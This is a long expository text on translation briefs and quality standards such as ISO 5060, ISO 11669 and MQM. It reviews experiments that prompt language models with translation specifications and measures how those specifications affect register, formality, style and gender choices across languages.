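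ISO 5060 covers the evaluation of finished translations. Under its final draft, ISO's *Translation services* (2023), an evaluator compares the translation with the source text, classifies the errors and assigns penalty points, which produce an error score and a quality rating. The evaluator uses the project's specifications to decide what counts as an error. ATC's *What is ISO 5060* (2024) explains that this should discourage evaluators from penalising wording merely because they prefer another.

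The method works best when the specifications are detailed. If the specifications for the UNSW text require polite Korean, every plain verb ending is an error. If they don't mention register, the evaluator has to judge what Korean universities normally do, and two evaluators might well disagree. Kayano and Sugawara (2025), in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, add that evaluators with vague specifications or none tend to focus on surface features such as correct words and fluent sentences, and so may overlook whether the translation achieves its purpose.

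### Quality as agreement with the specifications

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a system for classifying translation errors. It influenced ISO 5060, and researchers also use it to evaluate machine translation. Its definition of quality comes from Alan Melby, an American translation scholar, and Arle Lommel, and appears in Lommel (2013). Under this definition, a quality translation "demonstrates required accuracy and fluency for the audience and purpose", "complies with all other negotiated specifications" and takes end users' needs into account.

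The word "required" in this definition makes even accuracy depend on the purpose. Someone deciding whether a foreign email is worth reading properly needs a less accurate translation than a patient reading a medicine leaflet. The definition is therefore closer to Reiss's adequacy than to equivalence. It goes further than adequacy in one respect, because a critic can check a translation against terms the two sides negotiated instead of reconstructing the translator's purpose afterwards.

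Other specialists wanted a stricter standard. The American Translators Association's *Summary of Defining Translation Quality* describes a debate in which all the participants agreed that translations need some accuracy and fluency, and that providers should understand the client's purpose. They disagreed about what else quality means. On the narrower view, a good translation transfers the whole message, including its connotations, nuances and style, and usually reads as if a native speaker had written it for readers in the target culture. This combines Nida's naturalness with several of Koller's equivalences. A translator with no brief can aim for this standard, but under it a good summary that a client had asked for would not count as a good translation.

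By 2018 the MQM definition referred to the client's goals as well as end users' needs, but it still doesn't mention the author. The publisher who toned down Cardenal's book on Cuba could have specified a moderate travel report, and the translation would have complied. Nord's loyalty principle protects the author directly, while the MQM definition does so only if the client or the readers care about the author's views.

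### The usual parameters

Kayano and Sugawara draw on ISO 11669, ISO 17100 and professional practice for a shorter list of eight parameters. They treat the first three as essential for every translation, while the others depend on the project. The UNSW brief covers only some of them:

| Parameter | What the UNSW brief specifies |
|---|---|
| Purpose (essential) | information about the university |
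| Target audience (essential) | prospective international students and their parents |
| Style, register and tone (essential) | nothing |
| Terminology and reference material | nothing |
| Domain and legal requirements | nothing |
| Cultural adaptation | nothing |
| Length and formatting | a website, with no limit on length |
| Regional variety of the language | nothing |

Dan's message suggests that register belongs among the essentials, because a translator can see the message's purpose and still not know which pronoun to use. For the university, though, a translator can infer a suitable register from the purpose and the audience.

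*Structured Specifications and Translation Parameters*, a 2012 web page associated with Melby's research group at Brigham Young University, supports treating register separately. It notes that register is often hard to infer from the source text and that clients must define it for each language. For example, the client might ask a German translator to use "du" for an informal conversation between friends.

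The 2012 list has 21 parameters and includes audience and purpose twice, once for the source text and once for the translation, because these can differ between the two. In one of its examples, the source text urges young people to join a political movement, while the translation is meant to help foreign journalists understand the movement's goals. Vermeer's changed function thus appears as two entries on a form. A client who fills in both has to notice the difference, which a request to "translate this leaflet" would not show.

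### When the client gives no brief

Good figures on how often clients give no brief are hard to find. Nord's remark that clients often supply very little is based on professional experience. *Recommended Protocols for the Translation of Community Communications* (2024), from the Australian translators' institute AUSIT and the federation of ethnic community councils FECCA, tells clients to provide a brief that explains the purpose and intended use. Such basic advice suggests that clients sometimes leave this out, but it doesn't show how often.

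A translator without a written brief may still have the information it would contain. Kayano and Sugawara think the two sides typically agree on the essential requirements in advance, even if nobody writes them down. Barros reports that clients at the United Nations supply no style guides and have no formal agreement with the language services, only specifications. But most of the services have their own style rules, and translators also follow house terminology and earlier translations of similar documents. A new translator can learn from these much of what a brief would otherwise state, though someone who receives a single text from a stranger has no such help.

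Translators who lack information can ask the client, assume a standard use, or state an assumption and let the client correct it. The standards give some support to each option.

ISO 17100 requires the provider to try to get the information it needs, and translators to pass on their queries. *Translation tasks*, a company's instructions that closely match the ISO requirements, requires the translator to "raise any uncertainty as a query" with the project manager. In a large company, this manager may be the only person who talks to the client. At the United Nations, queries about the text usually go to the editors, although translators sometimes contact the client themselves. A client who has ordered a translation of seventeen words won't want to discuss 29 parameters, so asking about every small doubt is harder to justify.

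The 2012 list contains the clearest statement of a standard assumption. Unless the client says otherwise, the translator should translate the whole text and adapt it to the place where people will read it. The list's term for this is a "covert, localized translation", in House's sense of covert. Hatim suggests instead that people normally expect as much equivalence as possible. Both defaults would keep all the content, but the 2012 default involves more adaptation.

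Adapting to local habits by default can cause problems with facts. One example in the list is a British text for German readers in which the client wants the prices to stay in pounds. If the client has to ask for this, a translator without instructions might convert them to euros. But exchange rates change, and the shop may accept only pounds, so a translator without a brief would do better to leave the price in pounds and perhaps add an approximate figure in euros. The default is safer for punctuation, forms of address and letter layout, where adapting doesn't change what the author is committed to.

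Stating an assumption avoids some of this risk. *Standardized Translation Parameters* (2016), a later version of the list, notes that a translator can infer much of the information about the source text by examining it. The 2012 version of ISO 11669, in a passage quoted by Miyata and Miyauchi, recommends using such information to draft "preliminary project specifications" before translation begins. A translator who received the UNSW passage without a brief could send the client a note reading "university website, prospective students, polite register". The client would then only have to approve or correct the note, which is easier than writing a brief from scratch. ISO 17100's rule that the two sides confirm oral agreements in writing has a similar benefit, since either side may notice a misunderstanding.

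If the client doesn't answer before the deadline, the translator can deliver the text with a short note stating the assumption. The note helps only if it mentions something the client can judge. For example, a client who knows no Korean can say whether parents will read the page, but can't say much about verb endings.

### Rules that apply whatever the brief says

Some institutions set rules that hold for every job. According to Barros, a standing procedure at the United Nations requires accuracy, completeness and fidelity to the source text. These are equivalence norms, and fidelity presumably also forbids additions. The procedure also requires an appropriate style and register, which depend on the readers and the situation. Consistent terminology can fit either equivalence or skopos theory. It resembles Nida's concordance, but it also serves the purpose of UN documents, since delegates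 who read different language versions need to know that they are discussing the same thing.

The United Nations requires strict equivalence so that a delegate who reads a resolution in French finds the same commitments as a colleague who reads it in English. A skopos theorist could accept all three of the stricter rules because they serve this purpose. Skopos and equivalence theorists would disagree only when somebody wants an exception, such as a one-page summary for journalists. A functionalist would change the rules to suit the summary, while Koller would not call it translation proper.

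Outside such institutions, even completeness can depend on what the client wants. Under the 2012 list, clients can order a partial translation or a summary that leaves out the details. The list also includes the possible instruction that "preserving corporate style is more important than accuracy", which might be reasonable for a slogan but would be dangerous for a power tool manual.

Specialists disagree about how much a brief may change the requirements for a translation. Some think certain requirements are constant, so a client need not state them. Others prefer to state every requirement, because requirements can vary by project. Both groups want some accuracy and fluency in every translation, but they disagree about whether the minimum depends on the audience and purpose. This disagreement matters less for a translator without a brief, because a client who has said nothing has given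 no reason to go below the usual minimum.

Errors in the source text are a harder case. The Victorian Government's *Preparing for translations* tells clients to proofread their English first, because the translator "will translate everything as provided" and isn't responsible for correcting mistakes. This rule follows equivalence and protects the client from a translator who "corrects" something that was right, but it also means a mistake in the English can reach readers in every target language. If the UNSW passage had wrongly given the year of foundation as 1994, a translator who copied the date would have followed the rule but misinformed the students.

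The rule still allows a translator to report the error, using ISO's provision for queries. The United Nations often deals with the problem earlier, by applying editorial guidelines to the source text before it reaches the translators, so that they can be faithful to a better text. Without an editor or a client to consult, the translator has to fall back on the purpose, as Vermeer did with misprints. For the university's website, it is probably safest to keep the client's date and add a note to the client, because even an obvious slip may have an explanation the translator doesn't know. In a court document, the error should stay, marked as coming from the source.

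*What is Translation Quality (TQ)?* (2025) quotes a definition by the International Federation of Translators that combines the two traditions. It defines a translation as written output that "corresponds to source content according to agreed-upon specifications". The translation must therefore be related to the source text, but the parties decide what kind of relation that should be. Most everyday uses of machine translation have no agreed specifications beyond the language.

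The standards offer little help with using unedited machine translation. The 2015 edition of ISO 17100 excludes machine output that a person then corrects, according to *Translation services*, ISO's entry for the second edition now in preparation. ISO 5060 allows an evaluator to grade unedited machine translation, but the final draft of ISO 11669 states that no international standard sets requirements for using it, and gives only informative (non-binding) advice in an annex.

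## 2002 to 2026: From machine translation without a purpose to models given a brief

Until a few years ago, users could not give an ordinary machine translation program a brief. They chose two languages and pasted in a text, and the program returned a single version. Professional translators then corrected that version, which is called post-editing. Yamada (2023), in *Optimizing Machine Translation through Prompt Engineering*, describes post-editing partly as a way to make up for missing specifications, since the program had no information about the translation's purpose or readers.

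### Equivalence in the data and the scores

Developers built machine translation systems from sentences paired with existing translations. Statistical systems worked out which words and phrases usually correspond, and the neural systems that replaced them in the mid-2010s learned from the same kind of material. The pairs normally don't record what the translation was for. "I'll call you" may appear with "te" in a film subtitle and with "vous" in a business letter, and the system can use only the neighbouring words to choose between them. Kayano and Sugawara describe pre-neural systems as following formal equivalence.

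The usual scores were also based on equivalence. BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, counts how many words and short runs of words in the output also occur in a human translation of the same text, called the reference. Suppose the reference for Dan's message begins "Juste pour te prévenir" and a system writes "Juste pour vous prévenir". Three of the four words match, but only one of the three two-word runs does. The score drops even if Marie is a new tenant from Lyon who would expect "vous", because the output is compared with a reference whose translator had to guess at the relationship.

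*COMET* (2020) added the source text to the comparison. It converts the source text, the output and the reference into lists of numbers that are similar for sentences with similar meanings, even in different languages. A component trained on human ratings then predicts how a person would rate the output. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), this captures similarities of meaning that a count of matching words would miss. In Koller's terms, the standard moved from wording towards denotative equivalence, but COMET still had no input for the readers or the purpose.

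People who rate translations for research often have no brief either. Kayano and Sugawara note that the general task at the Conference on Machine Translation, where researchers compare systems, states no specifications because it tests general ability. Leaving them out is reasonable for users who only want the gist of a foreign page. The lack of a brief may also be one reason why about 80 per cent of the errors that raters marked in a 2021 evaluation by Markus Freitag and colleagues concerned accuracy or fluency.

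Researchers found ways to control single features of a translation, such as formality or terminology, but these methods often required special data or retraining. A large language model accepts instructions in ordinary language, so a user can type the brief above the text.

### The first briefs in prompts

Soon after GPT-4 came out, Yamada gave ChatGPT translation prompts that stated a purpose and an audience, which Yamada considers essential even in everyday jobs. One source text was a Japanese advertisement for foundation make-up, meant for a brand's website and aimed at women in their twenties. Without a brief, ChatGPT wrote that the foundation "enhances your natural beauty". When given the brief and asked for three versions, it wrote in one of them that the foundation would "amplify your inherent beauty" and leave a finish "indistinguishable from your natural skin". Yamada thought a professional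 would probably choose that version, but the target readers might not, because "inherent beauty" sounds rather stiff for an advertisement.

The other text was a Japanese idiom for friends who have shared hardships, literally "we ate rice from the same pot". Google Translate, DeepL and ChatGPT without a brief all kept the image of the pot. With a brief, ChatGPT offered "We have shared the same pot of rice", "We have been through thick and thin together" and "We've broken bread together". Yamada preferred the second. However, the line headed "purpose" was an instruction about method, to use natural expressions that people unfamiliar with Japanese culture could understand. This is close to Nida's naturalness, and it doesn't state what the sentence is for. The result shows that the model could follow a request for dynamic equivalence, but not that it could infer from a purpose when dynamic equivalence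 was appropriate. With two short texts and Yamada as the only judge, the experiment also can't show how often a brief improves a translation.

Sui He (2024), in *Prompting ChatGPT for Translation*, ran a more demanding test with a less encouraging result. GPT-4 translated a popular science article about time travel from English into Chinese four times, each with a different prompt. The first said only that the translation was for professional use. The second was a brief that named the original magazine, the place of publication, the readers and the aim of the article. The other two gave the model the role of a popular science author or translator. Four university lecturers graded these translations and a published human one without knowing which ones were by GPT-4.

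The human translation averaged 7.5 out of 10. The translator role received 5.75 and the author role 5.5, while the basic prompt and the brief tied at 4.5. When the lecturers graded the article in ten parts, the brief scored slightly lower than the basic prompt, with 51.5 points out of 100 against 52.5. Two of the four lecturers preferred the basic version by six points each, and the other two preferred the version with the brief, by six points and by two. With only one article and four graders, the results can't establish that the brief did harm, but they show no sign of a benefit.

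The content of He's brief may be part of the reason. It specified that a popular science article should become a popular science article for educated readers, which Vermeer would have expected a translator to assume anyway. It also gave no guidance on how freely to translate, although the published translator had been quite free, for example in giving the article a new title. One lecturer thought the title sounded exactly right for a popular science magazine, and another thought it was slightly off target.

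### Corporate statements from 33 companies

Kayano and Sugawara used texts that companies had already paid to have translated. They took passages on corporate philosophy from the annual "integrated reports" of 33 large Japanese companies, one from each industry on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. These reports combine financial results with an account of the company's aims. The philosophy passages are meant to impress investors, so they are partly operative texts in Reiss's sense. Each passage had five English versions:

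- the company's official translation
- the raw output of Google Translate
- ChatGPT's translation after a bare request to translate into English
- ChatGPT's translation with specifications, which named the company and the kind of report, gave international investors as the readers, asked for a version that would appeal to them, and told the model to add no information
- Google Translate's version after ChatGPT had revised it under similar specifications

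ChatGPT revised Google's translation without access to the Japanese text. In pilot experiments that included the Japanese, it had tended to produce a new translation instead of revising the existing one.

Two professional evaluators, both native speakers of English, compared all five versions with the Japanese text and the specifications, marking errors in accuracy, linguistic conventions such as grammar, and style. Eighteen readers, most with degrees in fields such as accounting or finance, saw the specifications but not the Japanese, and ranked the versions by overall appeal. The table gives the average weighted error for each evaluator, where lower is better, and the order of the readers' average rankings.

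| Version | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Readers' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official translation | highest | highest | 4th |
| Google Translate | 1.82 | 2.29 | 5th |
| ChatGPT, bare request | 1.04 | 1.28 | 3rd |
| ChatGPT with specifications | 0.70 | 1.29 | 2nd |
| Google Translate revised by ChatGPT with specifications | 0.38 | 1.03 | 1st |

ChatGPT's two direct translations show the effect of the brief most clearly. With specifications, the average error fell from 1.04 to 0.70 for the first evaluator but stayed level for the second, at 1.28 and 1.29. Kayano and Sugawara report a correlation of 0.985 between the two evaluators, but this appears to compare only five averages, one for each kind of translation. The evaluators clearly agreed that Google Translate was worse than ChatGPT, but not that the specifications helped. The same evaluator also sometimes marked an expression as an error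 in one version and let it pass in another.

The readers' rankings are better evidence in favor of the brief. They ranked ChatGPT's translations made with specifications above those made without them, by a small but statistically significant margin. The significance test seems to treat all 594 rankings as independent, although only eighteen people produced them, so the result is probably less certain than it looks.

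A style error added 1.5 points to the error score, an error in linguistic conventions 0.8 and an accuracy error 0.7, so one awkward phrase added more to the score than two mistranslations. Kayano and Sugawara based these weights on guidelines from the Japan Translation Federation, and they stress that style matters in material for investors. Choosing weights to suit the kind of text is consistent with skopos theory and with the ISO practice of judging errors against the specifications. But the prompts had asked for appealing English, and the scoring then gave the most weight to style. For a medicine leaflet, accuracy would need the highest weight, and the five versions might then rank differently.

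Asking for an appealing translation also affected the content. All Nippon Airways writes in Japanese that it believes in the possibilities of the sky. ChatGPT's version with specifications has "the limitless potential of the skies", and the revised version has "boundless potential", although both prompts told the model to add nothing. Kayano and Sugawara consider the first phrase effective because it sounds positive and aspirational. Investors will probably read it as ordinary corporate language, but the airline did not say that the potential was limitless. The eighteen readers could not have noticed the addition because they were not given the Japanese text.

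Kayano and Sugawara also scored the translations with COMETKiwi, a variant of COMET that compares the output directly with the source text and needs no reference translation. Google Translate received the highest average, 0.830, so a company choosing by this metric would have picked the version that readers had ranked last. ChatGPT with specifications scored 0.821, the revised version 0.810 and the official translations 0.783. The gaps between the three machine versions are smaller than the variation between companies, but the official translations are further behind.

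The airline's statement begins with *waku waku*, a Japanese expression for excitement. All four machine versions use "excitement". The official version keeps "waku waku" and explains that it is Japanese for "the joy and excitement of discovering the unknown". Kayano and Sugawara suggest that explanations like this one, which have no counterpart in the source text, may have lowered the official versions' automatic scores. They also think appealing to investors should take priority over conveying a Japanese identity.

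But the airline may have believed that sounding Japanese would appeal to investors. The case resembles Newmark's objection about Eton, because "waku waku" tells readers something about this airline that "excitement" would not. Nobody outside the company knows what it asked its translators to do. The evaluators judged their work against specifications that Kayano and Sugawara had written for the experiment, so a choice that suited the airline's own brief could count as an error. Other faults in the official versions would count as errors under almost any brief. The airline's text has a clause without a subject, and a construction company promises "bringing out the best out in people".

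### Brochures, editorials and medical information

A brief should matter a good deal for tourist brochures, because foreign visitors often lack background knowledge that the writers took for granted. In *Exploring the Role of Translation Brief Elements in Prompts*, Sharkas gave ChatGPT three brochure passages with five prompts, which included information about the text's function, the translation's purpose and the audience. ChatGPT did not treat cultural references as something the new readers might need explained. Whatever the prompt said, it translated imagery, emotive words and other persuasive devices faithfully, and the results were not always persuasive. A human translator who knows that a brochure is for foreign tourists can infer that a local festival needs a few words of explanation. ChatGPT apparently needed a direct instruction, so Sharkas recommends more specific and detailed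 prompts.

Lai and Li (2026), in *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, found a clearer benefit. GPT-5.2 translated four editorials from the Spanish newspaper El País into Chinese under four kinds of prompt. The first was a bare request, the second gave the model the role of an expert news translator, and the third described the background of the editorial. The fourth, the brief, combined this role and background with the intended readers and purpose. Each prompt was written in Spanish, English and Chinese, which made 48 translations. Two experienced annotators marked the errors independently, then agreed on a single record for each translation and used it to calculate a score out of 10.

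The brief averaged 8.66 and the bare request 7.84, with the other two prompts in between. Major style errors fell from 2.0 to 0.5 per translation, even though the stated purpose was to convey the author's opinion, stance and arguments accurately for the reader's reference, not to adapt the editorials freely. Over the twelve translations made with each kind of prompt, awkward phrases fell from 38 to 19, but unidiomatic ones stayed at about 40. The bare request produced no mistranslations and each of the other prompts produced three. That is too few to show that longer prompts cause mistranslations, but it is a reason to check the facts as well as the style.

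The automatic scores in Lai and Li's experiment again disagreed with the human ones. The bare request had the highest BLEU score, 48.80, and the brief had the lowest, 46.59. Each editorial had only one reference translation, so a translation could lose points for good Chinese that differed from it.

Lai and Li found no clear difference between prompts in Spanish, English and Chinese. In *Evaluating the Effect of Prompt Language on LLM-based Translation*, Bove, Di Cataldo and Maestroni got a different result when they used GPT-5.1 to translate ten Spanish advertisements into Italian. For seven of the advertisements, translations made with a brief in Italian received more votes than those made with the same brief in English. The evaluators saw only translations made with a brief, so their votes don't show whether either brief was better than a request with no brief.

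Deilen, Paasch-Kaiser and Krüger (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in intra- and interlingual translation*, tested GPT-4o on two tasks and found that more detailed prompts helped little in the first. The model had to turn a German article about skin cancer into Plain Language, a simplified German for lay readers. One prompt was a bare request. Another resembled a brief: it gave the model the role of a Plain Language translator, named the health magazine that would publish the text online, and required the text to be easy for people with reading difficulties to understand. The last prompt added two sample translations to this brief.

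The brief without examples did worst. On a readability scale that runs to 20, its text scored 17.78, against 18.21 for the bare request and 19.22 for the prompt with examples, though all three passed the threshold of 14 for Plain Language. Its text was also the only one with content errors. For instance, it said the disease is called black skin cancer because too much sun usually causes it, when the name comes from the tumour's colour. None of the three texts had much more than 300 words, while the human translator's had 958, so all three read more like summaries.

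Only the prompt with examples changed the form of address, from the informal "du" to the polite "Sie". The brief named the magazine but did not specify its form of address, and the model did not supply it by itself. Deilen and colleagues stress that this was a small exploratory test on a single text, and that rerunning the same prompts could give quite different results.

In the other task, GPT-4o translated ten YouTube comments from colloquial Catalan into German. A longer prompt, which described the comments, marked their colloquial expressions and included an instruction to preserve their register, helped in some cases. For an informal expression meaning passionate kissing, the bare request produced the neutral *küssen*, "to kiss", while the longer prompt produced *knutschen*, "to snog", which is much closer in tone.

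### When a brief helps

Briefs improved style more reliably than anything else in these experiments. Merx and colleagues likewise found that explicit instructions about purpose raised adaptedness by roughly 9 to 10 points, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how well a translation suits its audience and purpose. The gain is most likely to matter when tone is part of the message, as in a company's appeal to investors or Dan's apology to Marie.

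It is less clear how much new information a brief has to contain. The brief in He's experiment mostly repeated what the article already showed and brought no gain. Lai and Li's brief also repeated a good deal, since a model can recognise an editorial without help, yet it improved the translations. GPT-5.2 is a later model than GPT-4 and may make better use of such information, but the experiments also differ in genre, language and scoring, and the two results don't show which difference mattered.

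When the right choice depends on a convention, an example or a direct instruction seems to work better than a general statement of purpose. A model told to "use *vous*" doesn't have to infer the French pronoun from "The reader is my tenant." Vermeer expected the translator, as the expert, to work out such choices from the purpose. Users who know no French most need a model to do the same, because they can describe the reader but can't be expected to specify a pronoun.

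A longer prompt may also hide that information is missing. One of the Catalan comments in the experiment by Deilen and colleagues told two people, in very irregular spelling, that if they liked each other they should get together. Given the bare request, GPT-4o replied that the sentence had no clear meaning and asked for more context. Given the longer prompt, it produced the German for "get down to work", and when examples were added, the German for "hit the hay". Neither prompt explained what the comment meant, and a user who knew no Catalan would have had no reason to doubt either translation.

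## What language models do when no brief is given

A user who types only "translate this" leaves the model to decide on register, gender and closeness to the source text. Comparing its translations of the same sentence with and without a stated purpose can show how it decides, and Merx and colleagues did this in more than 50 languages. Without a brief, the larger models kept most of the meaning but often missed the tone that suited the situation.

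### Two scores for each translation

The main test set, BOUQuET, has 504 English sentences from conversations, social media, stories, how-to articles and other kinds of text. Notes on each sentence describe its register and situation. Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned these notes into short instructions about audience, tone and purpose, which a human annotator then revised. The instructions are the same for every target language, so the translating model still has to work out what a casual tone requires in French or Javanese.

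Four of Google's open models translated the sentences into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese. Three are Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the fourth is a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion. The prompt without a brief contained three sample translations and an instruction to translate into the target language with "no extra commentary", so the model had no chance to ask a question or state an assumption.

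Each translation received two scores from 0 to 100, one for how much of the meaning it preserved and one for adaptedness. The chat message "I am glad that you agree" illustrates the difference. The French version with "vous" conveys that the writer is glad, but it is too formal for a friend and loses the sarcasm.

One native speaker of each language scored 160 translations for meaning and adaptedness. The two scores usually rose and fell together, but they differed by more than 20 points for 12 per cent of the translations, and for 21 per cent of those from conversations. One Khmer translation received 100 for meaning and 50 for adaptedness, with the rater's comment, "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh."

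Gemini 3 Flash scored the full set. Its input included the source text, the instruction and the translation, but not whether the translating model had received the instruction. Its adaptedness scores correlated well with the human ones for French (0.82) but much less well for Ukrainian (0.57) and Khmer (0.54). Each language had only one human rater, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is Gemini's error and how much is that rater's taste. Gemini may also share some biases with Gemma, since both come from Google, but this is less of a concern because the main results were similar when Qwen3.5, from a different developer, did the translating.

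### What the instructions added

For the models with at least 12 billion parameters, instructions raised adaptedness by 10.2 points on average and the meaning score by only 2.6. When the judge compared pairs of French translations by the 27-billion-parameter model, it preferred the one made with an instruction in 72 per cent of cases and the one made without in 16 per cent.

The gain depended heavily on the kind of text. With the 27-billion model, adaptedness rose by 16.5 points for conversations and by 2.5 for how-to texts. On a second test set, French translations of social media posts gained 21 points, while those of news reports lost about one. Merx and colleagues suggest that models fall back on the written register that dominates their training data. News already has that register, so leaving out the brief makes almost no difference to news translations. This fits Vermeer's idea of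 an implied purpose, in which an article remains an article. A chat message should also remain a chat message, but the models were much worse at that without a brief.

Languages that build social distinctions into their grammar tended to gain most. Across the larger set of languages, Arabic and Japanese gained 20 to 28 points, and French, Italian and Dutch gained 13 to 16. Merx and colleagues write that languages with very little training data, such as Gujarati and Zulu, benefit little. This seems to conflict with their finding that the 27-billion-parameter model gained 17.8 points in Gujarati and 14.2 in Zulu.

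OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a more capable model, still needed a brief. It averaged 93.6 for meaning and 85.3 for adaptedness without instructions, and instructions added 10.4 points of adaptedness, about as much as for the Gemma models. The smallest model sometimes failed to process the extra text correctly. With instructions, 45.5 per cent of its Javanese outputs failed completely, up from 7 per cent. Many of these were in Indonesian, and some answered a question instead of translating it.

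The small gain in meaning is doubtful. When the judge could no longer see the instructions, translations made with them scored lower on meaning than those made without, falling from 98.7 to 96.3 for French and by 3.4 points for Khmer. This is probably because words like "Ah" and "finalement" look like additions to a judge who doesn't know that the message is sarcastic. Merx and colleagues warn that the judge had less information in this test and that there are no human ratings to check it against. Still, the result resembles the old dispute between Koller and the functionalists. Judged against the source text alone, the translation without a brief is slightly better. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025), by contrast, calls for translations to be faithful to their purpose and not merely to their source.

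### Is the comparison fair?

The judge marked every translation against the instruction, even when the model had not seen it. A model that writes "vous" to someone it knows nothing about is following the advice of the Office québécois de la langue française. It loses points only because the notes describe the two women as friends. The ten-point gap therefore includes both cases where the model overlooked a clue in the text and cases where it lacked a fact that no translator could have guessed.

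All the source texts were in English, which probably enlarges the gap. English gives few signs of the relationship between writer and reader, while Japanese verb endings often show it, so a model translating from Japanese into French might have less need for a brief.

Merx and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps to separate the two failings. They had the model write its own brief:

1. The model receives the English paragraph, with a tag marking the sentence it will have to translate.
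2. It writes a short instruction giving the likely setting, audience and tone.
3. It receives the sentence again, now with its own instruction instead of the paragraph, and translates it.

The table gives the average adaptedness for the five languages.

| Model | Sentence alone | With the paragraph | With a self-written brief | With the prepared instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 82.6 | 80.3 | 89.0 | 91.7 |
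| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 87.2 | 88.1 | 95.4 | 97.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | 88.2 | not tested | 95.7 |

Briefs that the models wrote themselves from the paragraph recovered 71 per cent of the gain for Gemma 3 and 80 per cent for Gemma 4. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from clues in the paragraph that the models could have used but did not. The remaining 20 to 29 per cent has at least two causes. The prepared instructions used notes that the paragraph may not have contained, and a stronger process produced those instructions.

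Giving the model the paragraph as raw context had little effect or made the result worse. On the second test set, where the documents are longer, raw context lowered Gemma 3's adaptedness by 10.6 points, but a brief that the model wrote from the same context recovered 74 per cent of the gain. Letting the model translate all the sentences together worked better than marking a single one, but was always much less effective than a brief. GPT-5.4 benefited more from raw context than the other models, though much of its average gain came from Javanese.

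A model can benefit from writing a brief before it translates, even though the brief restates what it has already read. Merx and colleagues found that Gemma 4's written reasoning tended to start with a draft translation and then go over single words, without addressing who would read them. Requiring the brief first changes that order to the one Reiss and Vermeer asked of human translators, which starts with setting the skopos. The method also resembles the "preliminary project specifications" that ISO 11669 recommends, except that no client saw the draft in the experiment. In a real program, a user could read the brief in their own language and correct it before the model translated.

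The quality of a self-written brief depends on the source text, and a short message with no surrounding text offers fewer clues than these paragraphs did. Self-written briefs helped least in Ukrainian, where Gemma 4 recovered 52 per cent of the gain, and most in Indonesian, where it recovered 88 per cent. The average scores don't show how often the model guessed the situation wrongly and confidently translated to fit that guess.

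### The default register

Without a brief, a model's choice of pronoun depends on the language as well as the situation. Merx and colleagues measured this with Gemma 3 on CoCoA-MT, a set of English sentences whose reference translations mark the formal and informal wording. The table shows how often the model chose the formal version, counting only translations that contained one of the marked forms.

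| Language | Chat | Telephone conversation | Call centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 66% | 60% | 95% |
| German | 11% | 10% | 78% |
| Spanish | 3% | 6% | 56% |
| Italian | 1% | 4% | 29% |
| Dutch | 0% | 4% | 29% |
| Hindi | 68% | 52% | 95% |
| Japanese | 37% | 27% | 70% |

The model was more formal in the call centre in every language, so it does react to the situation. Even so, it would usually translate the same English chat into formal French but almost never into formal Italian. The Italian default seems risky for a business, because many customers would expect the formal "Lei" from a call centre. But languages in which the model was more formal in chat had lower adaptedness on social media posts when there was no brief. This correlation is very strong (−0.96), though it covers only seven languages.

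A user can change which pronoun a model chooses by describing the social situation. Gemma 3 used the right register 93 per cent of the time when the prompt only described the situation, and 95 per cent when it stated "formal" or "informal". Guessing would give 50 per cent. This is encouraging for people who know their reader but not the language. It also qualifies the impression from the earlier experiments with single articles and brochures that a model needs direct instructions. In another test by Merx and colleagues, describing the context recovered 69 to 86 per cent of an instruction's benefit in French, Indonesian and Ukrainian. It recovered less than half in Khmer and Javanese, where the model had apparently learned less about which forms suit which situation.

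The 93 per cent figure comes from a revised experiment. In the first version, one scene meant to call for formality was a public discussion forum where two people have just met. Gemma 3 used formal language there 90 per cent of the time in Hindi and 72 per cent in Japanese, but only 7 per cent in German and 2 per cent in Spanish and Italian. Merx and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned how strangers talk online in each language, and they replaced the forum with a professional conference. Their reading is convincing for Hindi and Japanese, where formality rose well above the level in the table. The German, Spanish and Italian figures hardly differ from the model's usual behaviour in chat, so they might only reflect its default.

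### First names in a Japanese email

Register involves more than pronouns. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had GPT-4.5 translate five English emails from an American employee to a supervisor into Japanese. The bare request was "Please translate the following email to Japanese." A second prompt specified that the supervisor was Japanese and that the tone should be polite and natural. A third added rules of Japanese business etiquette.

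After the bare request, the model made some of the changes a Japanese reader would expect. It dropped the many English pronouns and added the respectful endings *-san* or *-sama* to the names. But it kept the first names, where Japanese business custom calls for the surname, and the habit of thanking the supervisor in advance for agreeing. With the second prompt, it switched to surnames. The sample email that Tenzer and colleagues print has a placeholder for the name. This makes the switch easier than it would be with a real email, because a model that sees only "Dear Judith" can't know Judith's surname.

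Fifty native speakers of Japanese rated the emails for politeness, directness and formality. Emails produced with the bare request averaged 5.52 out of 7, those from the prompt naming the reader 5.72, and those from the prompt with the rules 5.83. Both longer prompts scored higher than the bare request by a small but statistically significant margin, and the difference between the two was not significant. Most of these readers evidently found the translation without a brief acceptable. The raters were mostly women recruited online and only imagined themselves as the supervisor, so a real supervisor might be harder to please.

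In one email, an employee asks for two more days because a colleague hasn't updated a dashboard. In the most polite version, produced with the rules of etiquette in the prompt, GPT-4.5 added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". Such self-criticism is customary in Japanese, but here it makes the employee admit to a mistake that the English does not mention. The raters did not see the English, so they could judge only whether the email sounded right. By Nord's principle of loyalty, the employee should at least be told about the admission before sending the email.

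### The default gender

When the English leaves a person's gender open, models tend to choose the masculine, as the two in *ConGA* did. A translation can also be inconsistent. In one Italian example from the same work, the translation of "you're still dry, you're just being nice" uses the feminine *asciutta* for "dry" and the masculine *bravo* for "nice", so the person's gender changes mid-sentence. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) proposes a way to measure such defaults with Basque, whose grammar doesn't mark gender, so a model translating from it into Spanish has to pick a gender. Where both genders would fit, a steady preference for one over many sentences can reveal a bias, and this preference can be compared with official employment statistics.

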